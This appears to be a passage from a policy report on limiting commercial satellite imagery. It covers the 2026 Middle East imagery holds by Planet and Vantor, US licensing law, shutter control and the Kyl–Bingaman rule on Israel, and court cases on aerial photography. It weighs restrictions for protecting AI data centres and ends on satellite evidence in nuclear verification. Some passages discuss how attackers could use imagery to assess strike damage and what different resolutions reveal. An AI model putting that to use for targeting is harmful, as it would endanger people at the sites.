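| Lone attacker or small cell | yes | hardly anything |

The Houthis belong in the fourth row because the US State Department accuses Chang Guang of supplying them with pictures for targeting American forces. Chang Guang has denied helping groups hostile to the United States. The Houthis' targets included ships, and attacking a ship would require new pictures far more than attacking a data centre would.

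Restricting satellite pictures would be most effective against an armed group that has no sponsor and attacks from a distance. Such a group can't send somebody to look at the damage as easily as a local cell can, and it has no friendly government to ask for pictures. There may be few groups like this, because those with long-range missiles or drones have often received them from a state, which could also supply pictures. Cheap drones could change that by letting a group build its own weapons. The group would then depend on commercial sellers for detailed pictures of the damage, and would have to give a reseller a plausible identity and a means of payment.

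The same group could also try sellers outside the United States. One Dubai company advertises Chinese satellite pictures as free of export-licence delays, according to the Wall Street Journal's article in To Vima. A restriction on American companies alone would therefore slow the group down, and might push it towards a seller that asks fewer questions and whose records American investigators cannot see.

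## The 2026 limits on Middle East imagery

In 2026, American satellite companies restricted sales of imagery of an entire war zone for months. Planet Labs' restrictions matter most because its satellites photograph much of the Earth every day, whether or not anyone has ordered a picture. News organisations and other customers normally receive the pictures within hours, according to ETV Bharat's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026).

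### From four days to an indefinite hold

Planet lengthened the wait for its pictures in three steps, all within a month.

| Announced | Length of the hold | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 4 days | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| 9 March | 14 days | the same, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | indefinite, for all pictures since 9 March | the same as on 9 March |

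In March, Planet told customers that it wanted to stop adversaries from using its pictures to target civilians and allied and NATO personnel. It had consulted experts inside and outside government, but a spokesperson said no government had ordered the change, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet's April e-mail instead attributed the limits to the US government, which it said had asked all satellite imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery". Until the war ended, Planet would release pictures only case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

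Under the 14-day rule, pictures taken up to 21 March were due for release by 4 April. The new rule therefore also covered nearly two weeks of pictures whose delay had already ended.

Planet's satellites kept taking pictures during the blackout. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that the company had restored access after almost four months, including to pictures taken in that period. The restored access was either brief or incomplete, because Planet and Vantor were limiting pictures of the region when the fighting flared up later that month.

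The limits have since eased. On 6 October the reseller Apollo Mapping told customers, in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, that the zones it couldn't deliver sharp pictures of had "shrunk significantly". Some of these zones had been in Europe and North America. In November Planet had still only partly restored access, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times opinion video. Customers may have to ask about each place separately. Apollo Mapping invites them to send their area of interest and a project description, and then checks whether it can deliver.

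### Vantor's standing rules

Vantor restricts images by place and customer more than by age. During a conflict, it may limit who can order new images or buy existing ones of areas where American or allied forces are operating or that are under enemy attack. It has restricted images of American bases for years, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026), and says it has never given news outlets images of American or allied forces.

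In March Vantor promised not to delay the pictures of Iran and the wider region that it gives journalists through its news programme. The sharp pictures it released early in the war mostly showed damage to Iranian sites, and CJR found that Vantor's occasional releases from the Gulf soon stopped. The releases therefore showed the public more of the damage from American and Israeli strikes in Iran than of the damage from Iranian strikes on American bases.

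The two companies' accounts of the government's role differ. Planet wrote that Washington had asked all providers, but Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, The Jerusalem Post reported in April. Both statements could be true if officials saw no need to ask a company whose own rules already imposed most of the limits they wanted. In *What U.S. Restrictions on Satellite Imagery Mean for Iran Reporting*, Christoph Koettl of The New York Times counts five American providers that cut off access to sharp pictures soon after the war began. When CJR asked the smaller American providers about their policies, ICEYE, Satellogic and Capella Space did not respond, and BlackSky declined to comment.

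### A request from the largest customer

The US government has published no order behind any of these limits. It has the power to issue one, known as shutter control, but had never formally used that power by May 2026, according to CJR. A SatNews article from that month describes the limits as shutter control enforced by the Pentagon but cites no order, and Planet's e-mail calls the step voluntary.

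A company may comply with a request because an order could follow. Satellite operators need a government licence, and ETV Bharat reports that in practice they restrict pictures themselves to avoid sanctions. Ollie Ballinger, who researches conflicts using satellite pictures, argues in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (2026), his video with the journalist Zach Toombs, that official pressure also influences the companies because the government is their biggest customer. Planet's defence and intelligence work grew by more than 50 per cent in 2025.

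That customer's budget was also in doubt. In September 2025 the House Intelligence Committee voted to restore money that the White House had cut from the National Reconnaissance Office's purchases of commercial imagery, according to Breaking Defense's *House Intel Committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys* (2025). A company could see the risk in refusing without being threatened, and there is no public evidence that anyone made a threat. Planet may also have agreed with the government. It took its first two steps before the request it disclosed, which fits either concern for soldiers' safety or a wish to please an important customer.

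The government can make a request without meeting the legal limits on an order's area and duration, and can easily keep it quiet. Planet and Vantor (then called Maxar) had limited pictures of Gaza and its surroundings after October 2023, and in May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed companies to limit pictures of its territory. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the only difference in 2026 was that the public knew. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on space security, said the size of the area was also new. In *'It probably will start a precedent'* (Gohd, 2026), she said she expected the decision to set a bad precedent for transparency.

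### The case for holding pictures back

On 2 March CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet released details of the strike, but an Iranian officer could have learned from the news whether the drone had hit its target. A day later The New York Times published a first overview of the damage to American military sites across the Gulf. On 6 March Planet began its first delay in releasing imagery.

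An attacker can use a picture like CNN's to decide whether to fire again and how to correct the aim. Recent pictures can also reveal temporary camps, parked aircraft and supply lines. SatNews says the blackout is meant to prevent both. It also says, citing unnamed "frontline reports", that forces in the region used commercial pictures early in the war to guide missile attacks.

CJR found no proof that Iran bought American pictures, but the argument doesn't depend on such proof. CSIS's *Responding to OSINT* argues that openly available information narrows the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced actors. The United States has its own spy satellites, so its forces lose little when commercial pictures disappear from the market, while a weaker opponent may lose a good deal.

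Iran's own satellite weakens this case but doesn't refute it. One satellite can photograph only so many places on each pass, and cloud will hide some of them. Planet's fleet photographs nearly everything, so it can catch what a single satellite misses. When The Washington Post searched older Planet pictures of American bases, it found ten damaged or destroyed structures that didn't appear in the pictures Iran had released. Iran may have known about all ten and chosen not to publish them. But the finding makes it plausible that even a well-supplied attacker could have learned something new from American pictures.

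### What different delays achieve

In *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence*, the national security lawyer Villanueva (2026) distinguishes evidence, which documents what has happened, from operational intelligence, which helps an armed force decide what to do next. The same picture can be both. Delaying its release is meant to make it too old to guide a strike but still useful as evidence.

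How long a picture stays useful for targeting depends on the target. In July the European Union's Copernicus programme delayed its pictures of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours at the US government's request, according to the Italian magazine Internazionale, citing Joseph Clark of The Economist. A ship can travel hundreds of kilometres in that time, so even this short delay makes a picture nearly useless for hitting a moving ship.

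A 24-hour delay may be too short to stop an attacker from using satellite images to judge damage. The recorded July strikes on the two data centre sites in Bahrain came two and three days apart, so a 24-hour delay would have left time to check an image before the next strike. Planet's original four-day delay was longer than both gaps. After 14 days, most aircraft and temporary camps will have moved. Sam Lair, a research associate at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem", and that he wasn't sure the indefinite hold did.

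Lair's argument is strongest for things that move. A destroyed radar building looks much the same after two weeks as after two days, so an attacker who can wait may still learn from a delayed picture whether to strike again. This is probably the best argument for the indefinite hold, but it applies only to places that Iran was attacking, and Planet's rule also covered all of Iran.

### Who lost access

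Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubts that the limits worked. He said that after the American companies stopped supplying pictures, competitors, some of them Chinese, quickly offered pictures of the same places. Ballinger likewise argues that Iran could get what it needed from Chinese satellites. The evidence about Iran's suppliers supports both views. American officials thought that Iran's accuracy improved over the summer, after months of restrictions. This makes it hard to believe that the limits had a large effect, though Iran might have improved more without them.

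Journalists could also buy the same views from foreign companies, and some did. CJR lists resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany, and reports that Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single picture. Airbus would not discuss its policy for the region. During the restrictions, Koettl's newspaper showed that the United States had bombed what appeared to be a drinking-water facility. Reporting continued during the blackout, but it was slower and more expensive.

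Planet's daily coverage was harder to replace than any single picture. Withholding it hurts people who are searching for something more than attackers who have already chosen a target. Such an attacker can order a picture of the target elsewhere, but a journalist often doesn't know where the damage is. Logan Williams of the investigative group Bellingcat said that Planet's frequent, wide coverage had helped his team find new stories and follow ships smuggling stolen grain.

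The best-known example of the pictures' use is the investigation of a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February, which Iran says killed 175 people. Planet's pictures from before and after the strike showed heavy damage to the school and destroyed buildings in a neighbouring compound of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. They helped several news organisations conclude within days that the United States had probably carried out the strike. The Pentagon initially disputed this. By early April, news organisations were reporting that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). However, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told Congress that the matter was still under investigation.

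The journalists had these pictures because Planet had not yet imposed its first delay. With a 14-day delay, they would have received them around the middle of March, after the period that Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, considers most important for checking official claims, the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike. But the pictures would still have come out and shown the same damage. Under the April rule, Planet would have released them only if it agreed that they were urgent or in the public interest.

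Free satellite images could fill only part of the gap. The New York Times used Copernicus images to show the extent of Israel's destruction of towns in southern Lebanon. But Clark points out that Copernicus images would be too coarse to count the people crowded around an aid distribution point in Gaza. Samson said that organisations following refugees also use Planet's images. Ballinger and Toombs warn that the restrictions make it harder to assess what people in a war zone need.

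The limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, and the need to protect American troops does not explain this well. Planet's stated aim of protecting "allied" personnel could include the Israeli troops fighting there, but that aim is much broader than keeping American bases safe.

Several critics suspect that the government mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment. Samson thought the hold affected the American public's understanding of the war more than the battlefield. Lair guessed that pictures of dead schoolgirls and American service members had prompted it. SatNews goes further, stating that investigators have confirmed a direct link between the blackout and efforts to hide damage to American bases. Its evidence is The Washington Post's count of 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment, far more than the government had acknowledged. That count shows officials understated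 the damage, but not why they asked for the blackout. The rule's breadth gives better grounds for suspicion, because hiding American troop movements didn't require withholding month-old pictures of Iranian towns.

### What the limits could do for a data centre

Planet's hold began with pictures taken on 9 March and left older ones on sale, so it couldn't conceal a data centre already pictured in the archive. Vantor's rules allow it to restrict old pictures, but it can't recall copies that customers already have or remove pictures from its competitors' catalogues.

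A two-week delay in releasing images of a damaged data centre would postpone a second strike based on them, but wouldn't prevent it. Amazon's repairs were expected to take months, so a two-week-old picture would usually still show the current state of the building. During the delay, the owner could move customers' data elsewhere and the government could bring in air defences. This benefit disappears if the owner reports what has failed in a public status log, as Amazon did in March.

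A long hold could hide only new construction in a data centre's layout. At Ajman, most of the steel frame went up in less than five months, so a hold of nearly four months could cover much of the period before the roof goes on, when sharp images may show the interior layout. The free 10 m images would still show that something large was being built.

Even the long hold did less lasting harm to verification than it could have, because Planet's satellites kept photographing the region and the company later reopened the archive. Verifiers could then fill in the missing months. If the government had asked Planet to stop photographing the region, there would have been no images of those months to release.

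### The House committee's plan

On 20 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved the Intelligence Authorization Act for the 2027 fiscal year, a bill that would tighten government control over commercial satellite companies under contract with the US government. According to one line in the committee's summary (House Intelligence Committee, 2026), the bill would "enforce restrictions" requiring these companies to keep from the public any "sensitive imagery that could harm national security". According to Militarnyi, the committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American spy agencies, to draw up a new plan for regulating companies that work with the government.

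Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* concluded that the bill would end the companies' ability to regulate themselves. The summary supports a narrower reading, because it mentions only companies with government contracts and the word "enforce" suggests that at least some of the restrictions already exist. Even so, few large American operators could avoid the rule, since Planet and Vantor both have such contracts. The bill would turn what Planet describes as a request into an obligation, and a company could no longer present a refusal as its own policy.

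The summary doesn't define sensitive imagery, set a maximum delay or confine the rule to war zones, so the rule could delay images of an American airbase for a week or a data centre in Texas for years. ICEYE asked for operators to have a say in designing the system, while Vantor said only that it was reviewing the bill. The committee advanced the bill by voice vote, the last step that BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, records.

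## American law on pictures taken from above

The House committee's bill would limit what satellite companies may sell, as the Kyl–Bingaman Amendment already does. Congress added the amendment to a defence bill in 1996, and it has restricted American satellite pictures of Israel ever since. Its history shows how well a government can keep a place blurred when foreign companies photograph it too. A government that wanted to blur data centres would probably use the amendment as its starting point.

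### The Israel rule

Under the amendment, a federal agency may license a company to collect or sell satellite pictures of Israel only if the pictures are "no more detailed or precise" than those available from commercial sources. A second clause in U.S. Congress' *Conference Report on H.R. 3230* applies the same test to pictures the government itself declassifies. The limit therefore loosens as other commercial sources offer more detailed pictures. Representative Walker said he would vote for the defence bill but objected that this provision contradicted bipartisan efforts by Congress.

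Regulators set the limit at 2 m in 1998 for all sensors, including radar and optical cameras. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told NPR that no similar limit protects the United States itself (Michigan Public, 2023).

The Commerce Department counts a resolution as available only if non-American sellers offer it "readily and consistently" and in sufficient quantities. In October 2018 the satellites were licensed by NOAA, the department's ocean and weather agency. Its *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery*, published that month, acknowledged that foreign satellites were taking pictures of Israel sharper than 2 m. But sellers offered very few of them, customers had to apply, and the terms of sale often stopped buyers from passing them on, so NOAA kept the limit at 2 m.

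Less than two years later the licensing office reached the opposite conclusion. Brothers (2020), in *Kyl-Bingaman Update*, counted 12 companies in eight foreign countries that operated satellites with a resolution sharper than 2 m and sold the pictures. The office approached 16 operators and resellers. Five sold such pictures of Israel, so buyers could get them even though seven didn't sell them and four gave no clear answer or none at all. The office then measured 12 sample pictures to check that the sellers weren't exaggerating, and the sharpest had a resolution of 0.4 m.

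Brothers also noted that the rule did not cover American resellers, who need no satellite licence and so could already sell foreign pictures of Israel at any resolution. A shop in Colorado could sell a 0.4 m picture from a foreign satellite, while the American company with a better satellite could sell nothing sharper than 2 m.

In July 2020 the Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) changed the limit to 0.4 m, for archive pictures as well as new ones. A picture at 0.4 m has 25 times as many pixels for the same piece of ground as one at the old limit. An Israeli defence ministry official warned that terrorists could use the sharper pictures to pinpoint military and civilian infrastructure, according to Israel Hayom's *High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel* (2020). But foreign companies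 were already selling pictures that sharp, so the change mostly let American companies compete with them, and probably made the pictures cheaper and easier to get.

The resolution limit for satellite pictures of Israel may be out of date again. Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue* still gave it as 40 cm in October 2023, and Airbus now sells 30 cm pictures. However, the legal test is whether Airbus and others readily sell 30 cm pictures of Israel, and a general price list doesn't show that.

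### Three tiers of licence

The Israel limit is one condition in the licence that every American satellite operator needs. The other conditions are in Part 960 of Title 15 of the federal regulations, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (eCFR, 2020). The Commerce Department places each satellite system in one of three tiers, based on who else sells "substantially the same" data.

| Tier | Who else sells such data | Can the government order temporary limits? | Can it add special conditions? |
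|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sellers without an American licence, such as foreign companies | no | no |
| 2 | only other American licence holders | yes | no |
| 3 | nobody | yes | yes, normally for up to three years |

Data are substantially the same if a buyer could use one product in place of the other. The department compares factors such as their sharpness, how often the satellites can photograph a place, and any limits that foreign governments put on sales. When foreign competitors start to offer substantially the same data, a system moves to a lower tier with fewer rules. The Space Review explains that the government had little to gain from restricting satellites when customers could buy equivalent pictures abroad.

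A satellite that takes much sharper pictures than any competitor's would start in Tier 3. Vantor's planned 20 cm satellites might start there if nobody else sells such pictures by 2029. The Pentagon or the State Department can then ask for special conditions. The Commerce Department has to consider whether the risk is specific and compelling, whether the condition would be effective, and whether it covers only data that no other source offers. A condition lasts up to a year, and the Commerce Department can extend it twice. The Secretary of Defense or State must personally request any further extension.

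Those time limits have mattered. In August 2023 the licensing office lifted certain restrictions, according to Defense Daily's *NOAA Eliminates Certain Restrictions on Commercial Remote Sensing Companies*. The office said these restrictions had kept companies from offering the public everything their satellites could do. The Israel limit stayed because a statute requires it.

All three tiers carry a condition that increases access. If a government asks for data that an American company's satellite has collected over that government's territory, the company must offer the data on reasonable terms, unless the law or the licence forbids it. A state can therefore see how its own data centres look to American satellites, but the condition gives it no right to pictures of a rival's.

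### Ordering a company to stop

The regulations call shutter control a "limited-operations directive". The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State must personally decide that one is necessary and describe the interest at risk. The Commerce Department then immediately notifies the companies. If the Commerce Secretary disagrees, the dispute goes to the president's national security adviser and possibly to the president, but the limits apply in the meantime.

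A memorandum attached to the regulations states that limits should cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary, and that the departments should consider milder measures than a ban, such as delaying pictures or lowering their quality. But the memorandum creates no legal rights, so a company could not rely on it in court to challenge an overly broad order.

The government can't use this power on a Tier 1 system. Townsend, an American army officer who advised the Joint Staff on space policy, points out in *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat* (2021) that more American satellites will become exempt from shutter control as foreign ones improve. A voluntary request like those of 2026 can cover every tier, which may be partly why the government preferred to ask.

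Townsend expected news organisations to challenge an order in court, and thought a company might ignore one because the maximum fine was only $10,000. But the statute counts each day as a separate violation, so a year of defiance could cost $3.65 million. The licensing office, CRSRA, can also ask a court to suspend or end the operations of a company that has substantially broken the rules. Townsend also acknowledged that few companies would risk losing the government as a customer.

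The online text of Part 960 dated 6 August 2026 shows no amendments since 2020. In March 2026 the Office of Space Commerce (2026) proposed a new process for approving activities such as satellite servicing and manufacturing in orbit, but left out remote sensing because existing law clearly covers it.

U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1325* (2025), which the House passed on 24 March 2025, would require an annual list of licences by tier, with the reasons for each decision. Outsiders could then see which satellites the government has the power to restrict. The bill would also cut the time limit for reviewing an application from 120 days to 60 days, the deadline already set in the regulations. PolicyRisk's *Commercial Remote Sensing Amendment Act of 2025*, an entry on a legislation-tracking website, still listed the bill as "Passed House" in September 2026.

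### Two cases about factories

The licensing rules do not protect American factories from being photographed, so an owner who objects needs another legal argument. Two court cases about pictures taken from aeroplanes show the options.

In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court considered aerial photographs of a 2,000-acre chemical plant in Midland, Michigan. After Dow refused a second inspection, the Environmental Protection Agency did not seek a warrant but hired a commercial photographer, who flew over the plant with a standard mapping camera at heights between 1,200 and 12,000 feet. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable government searches. The majority considered the open areas of a large plant more like a field than like the private grounds of a house.

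An American regulator can therefore photograph the outside of a data centre from an aeroplane without the owner's consent. The law on satellites is less certain, because the majority added that the government might need a warrant to use sophisticated equipment not generally available to the public, "such as satellite technology". That remark was not part of the ruling, and the reason for it has largely disappeared, since anyone can now buy a sharp satellite picture for little more than $100.

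Thermal pictures could raise a different problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that federal agents needed a warrant to point a thermal camera at a man's house. The Court relied heavily on the special privacy of the home, so an owner would find it hard to extend the ruling to a data centre.

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it doesn't prevent Epoch AI, a competitor or a foreign army from buying the same picture. For private photographers, the more relevant case is *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), which a federal appeals court decided under Texas law.

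Two brothers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, took 16 pictures of an unfinished duPont plant from an aeroplane, for a client they refused to name. DuPont said the plant would use a secret process for making methanol, and that an expert could work it out from the pictures because part of the plant had no roof yet. The brothers replied that they had flown in public airspace and broken no law. The court held that aerial photography "from whatever altitude" was still an improper way to discover duPont's secrets. It thought it unreasonable to make duPont pay to roof a building site to defeat what it called "a school boy's trick". The case had not yet gone to trial, so the court did not decide whether the pictures revealed the process.

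The parallel with a data centre is close, since a hall without its roof may also reveal its layout. "From whatever altitude" seems to include orbit, too. But changes since 1970 would hurt an owner's case. Information is a trade secret only if others can't readily find it out by proper means and the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The Christophers made a special flight over one plant, whereas satellites now routinely pass over every building site and their operators keep the pictures for sale. A judge might well doubt that a company that knew this and left a valuable design uncovered had taken reasonable steps.

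The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes "lawful means of acquisition" from what it counts as improper. But the official commentary on the model law that most states have adopted still gives the duPont flight as an example of lawful conduct that can be improper.

An owner would have the best chance of winning a trade secret lawsuit against a competitor who ordered pictures of an unroofed hall to copy its layout. A suit against Epoch AI would be much harder to win, because its estimates don't explain how to build anything. A military attacker has no reason to worry about such a lawsuit.

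Companies may find the trade-secret argument more useful for hiding documents than for blocking overhead pictures. In 2025 a company planning a gas plant to power data centres in Tucker County, West Virginia, blacked out much of its air permit application as confidential business information, and the state regulator accepted this. If the practice spread, it could hinder analysts who rely on permits, such as those at Epoch AI, more than lower-resolution images would.

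### Data centres on military land

Sections 795 to 797 of Title 18 of the US Code restrict pictures of "vital military and naval installations or equipment" that the president has designated as needing protection. Without a commander's permission, it is a crime to photograph them, to use an aircraft to do so, or to publish or sell the pictures. Each offence carries up to a year in prison. The designation comes from a 1950 order by President Truman, which covers military installations and equipment that the armed forces have classified, including those on bases and at companies that develop or make classified military equipment.

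These sections could become relevant to AI because some data centres may soon stand on military bases. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to identify suitable land on its installations and lease it for data centres and related projects, and in October the Air Force invited proposals for five of its bases. Truman's order covers classified military installations and equipment, so it would probably not cover a company's commercial hall merely because the hall was on a base. It would be more likely to cover a hall that the Pentagon used for its own classified work. It might also cover a data centre away from any base if a company used it to develop classified software for weapons and a court accepted software as military equipment.

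The sections probably would not keep satellite pictures off the market even then. Section 796 covers aircraft and other devices for "flight in the air", which hardly describes a satellite. The other two sections aren't limited to aircraft, so prosecutors could try to apply them to a company selling satellite pictures of a designated site. But online maps have shown American bases for decades, and the known prosecutions concern people with cameras or drones. In 2024, for example, a Chinese graduate student received six months in prison for flying a drone over naval shipyards in Virginia.

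Other rules deal specifically with drones. A 2016 aviation law told the Federal Aviation Administration to set up a process for limiting drone flights over critical sites such as refineries and power plants. The agency was slow to act, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered it to propose the rules promptly. A data centre could benefit if it counted as critical infrastructure. Since 2013 Texas has banned using drones to photograph private property for surveillance, with many exceptions. A federal appeals court upheld that law in 2023.

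Rules on drones serve a security purpose that rules on pictures don't, because a drone can carry a weapon. But a ban on drone flights over data centres would also stop thermal surveys like SynMax's, and attackers could still see the sites in satellite images.

### A rule for listed data centres

Under its present regulations, the Commerce Department could not prohibit American satellite companies from selling sharp pictures of a list of important AI data centres. The 2020 rules ended most limits on resolution and barred the government from adding conditions to a licence after issuing it, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*. The department could issue a limited-operations directive, but it would have to be temporary and couldn't cover Tier 1 systems. For a ban, the department would have to amend the regulations,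 or Congress would have to pass a statute, as it did for pictures of Israel.

The new rule would apply to American satellite operators and anyone else operating a satellite from the United States, but not to Airbus, the South Korean and Chinese operators, or the American resellers that sell their pictures. Part 960 covers only instruments in orbit, so companies such as Vexcel could still photograph the sites from aircraft.

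The limit determines how much the rule would hide. The table compares a hole 5 m across in a damaged roof, a cooling fan 5.5 m across like those at Google's Omaha site, and the whole 100,000 m² building at Ajman.

| Sharpest picture allowed | Pixels across the fan | Pixels covering the hole | Pixels covering the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 18 | 218 | 1.1 million |
| 40 cm | 14 | 123 | 625,000 |
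| 2 m | 3 | 5 | 25,000 |
| 10 m | about half | a fifth | 1,000 |

The building would still be visible under any of these limits, so the rule would do little to stop an attacker from finding it. At 40 cm an analyst could still count the large fans and see the damage. At 2 m the fans would blur together and the hole would be a smudge. The 2 m limit would make it harder for an attacker to judge the damage, unless they had another supplier. It would also stop anyone from measuring the site's cooling with American satellite pictures.

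The government would also have to decide what to do about foreign sellers. If it copied the Israel rule and let American companies match what foreign sellers offer, the limit would start at about 30 cm, and American companies could sell nearly everything they sell now. If it set a fixed limit of 2 m, customers could buy sharper pictures from Airbus. That limit would also fail one of the government's tests for special conditions in Tier 3, which requires that a condition cover only data no other source offers.

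The US government could ask other governments to join in. Townsend found one successful precedent, from the Gulf War of 1990–91, when the United Nations stopped sales of satellite pictures to Iraq. The only foreign supplier then was the operator of France's SPOT satellite, which had a resolution of 10 m. The operator also agreed not to sell to the media, in case the pictures reached Iraq indirectly. Today the US would need the cooperation of many more countries, including China. Canada can order its operators to stop, much as the US can, but some European countries with capable satellite companies may have no legal power to do so.

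If the government published its list of data centres, anyone could see which ones it considered most important, and an attacker would have an official counterpart to Epoch AI's ranking. A secret list would be safer at first, but every satellite company would need a copy to comply, and customers would soon notice the coarse patches in otherwise sharp pictures.

Such patches have already given away military sites. In 2018 Matt Korda reported that the Russian map service Yandex had blurred more than 300 places in Israel and Turkey, including bases, bunkers and airfields, which in effect mapped them. The Kyl–Bingaman Amendment avoids this problem because it covers the whole of Israel, so the blurring doesn't show which sites are military. To protect data centres in the same way, the government would have to blur whole counties, which would also obscure farms, roads and floods.

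Germany's system offers a way to avoid visible patches. German companies check each order against a government database, based on the picture's sharpness, the place and the customer. They can refuse a suspicious buyer and still sell the same picture to a known researcher. A refusal would still suggest to that buyer that the place was sensitive, but other people would not see the refusal, and a buyer would have to ask about one place at a time to reconstruct the list of sensitive places.

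## Public and secret images in nuclear verification

US law lets the government stop American companies from photographing a place by satellite. From 1972 until February 2026, treaties required the United States to let the Soviet Union, and later Russia, photograph American missile sites from orbit. Rival governments have used satellite pictures as evidence in nuclear arms control for longer than in any other field, and they have used both secret and public pictures.

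### The promise not to interfere

The treaties relied on national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring of another state's compliance, chiefly by satellite. In the two agreements of 1972, which limited missile defences and missile launchers, each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring and not to hinder it by deliberate concealment. Later treaties on nuclear missiles repeated both promises.

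The ban on concealment didn't require either side to change how it already built things. In the 1970s American crews put shelters over missile silos to keep out the weather while rebuilding them, and the Soviet Union complained that its satellites couldn't see underneath. The United States eventually cut the size of the shelters by about half. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further by letting the United States ask the Soviet Union, up to six times a year, to open the garage roofs at a base for one type of mobile missile and leave the launchers in view for 12 hours.

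Each government had good satellites and needed only to satisfy itself that the other was complying, so both could keep their pictures secret.

The last of these treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the central limits informally. Accepting the offer would probably not have preserved the promise on satellites, because Russia offered to keep only the numerical limits, "without verification", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if something now blinds an early-warning satellite, analysts could suspect that an attack has begun.

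Parts of the rule remain in older agreements. A 1971 agreement requires the two governments to tell each other about signs of interference with missile-warning systems if it could lead to nuclear war. A 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests bans interference with the monitoring of those tests. Neither bans hiding missile launchers from the other government's satellites.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an interim agreement that would restore the rule, keep New START's limits and have each side expose its weapons to satellites at agreed times. This would avoid on-site inspections, which are politically difficult. Satellites can count launchers, but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, which New START's inspectors counted in person.

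### Yongbyon, 1993

In 1992 North Korea opened its nuclear centre at Yongbyon to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent fuel, all in 1990, but the inspectors' samples pointed to several rounds of separation over a longer period. That would mean North Korea had produced more waste than it had declared, and perhaps more plutonium.

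Pictures from American reconnaissance satellites suggested where the waste might be. The agency's board of governors, which consists of 35 member states, saw them in a closed session in February 1993. Inspectors had already visited one of the two suspected sites and found a single-storey building. Pictures taken years earlier showed workers constructing it with another storey below, then banking earth around it. The lower storey was no longer visible to visitors by 1992, but North Korea could not remove the evidence from the earlier pictures.

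Within days the board called on North Korea to admit inspectors to both sites within a month. North Korea instead announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board referred the case to the UN Security Council by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. The pictures helped to persuade a large majority of governments, but the agency never carried out the inspections it had asked for.

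North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the evidence came from a country with which it was still formally at war. Even governments that distrusted North Korea had reasons for unease. A state that supplies secret pictures decides which country comes under suspicion, and it can withhold any picture that doesn't support its case. In 1993 most of the board's members could not take comparable pictures themselves. The agency also risked looking like a branch of the supplier's intelligence service, as the UN commission disarming Iraq later did. In early 1999 newspapers reported that the United States had used that commission's work for its own spying, and by the end of the year the UN had replaced the commission.

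The samples weakened these objections considerably, because the agency had collected them itself and had found the discrepancy without the American pictures. The pictures mainly showed it where to look next.

### Iraq, 2003

On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council declassified satellite pictures of sites in Iraq, including two of a munitions depot at Taji. Powell said some of the depot's bunkers held chemical weapons, and pointed to a guard building and a decontamination truck as the signs. Both were gone in the later picture, which Powell took to mean that Iraq had cleaned up before UN inspectors arrived. He admitted that he, like the average person, found the pictures hard to interpret.

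Powell's slides were public, but hardly anyone outside the American government could test his interpretation of them. Doing so would have required the sharper originals and other pictures of the depot from before, between and after the two dates. Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA in 1993, was by then in charge of the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq. Because his inspectors knew the site, he could tell the council nine days after Powell's presentation that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine.

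After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of chemical weapons. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the supposed decontamination trucks could have had innocent uses, such as firefighting. It also found that some of the apparent increase in activity at Iraqi depots may have come from American satellites photographing them more often. Suppose a truck stands at a depot on one day in five. A satellite that takes two pictures a month will photograph it 0.4 times on average, and one that takes ten will photograph it twice, although nothing at the depot has changed. An outsider can discover this mistake only by seeing all the pictures, including those without a truck.

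### The agency's own pictures

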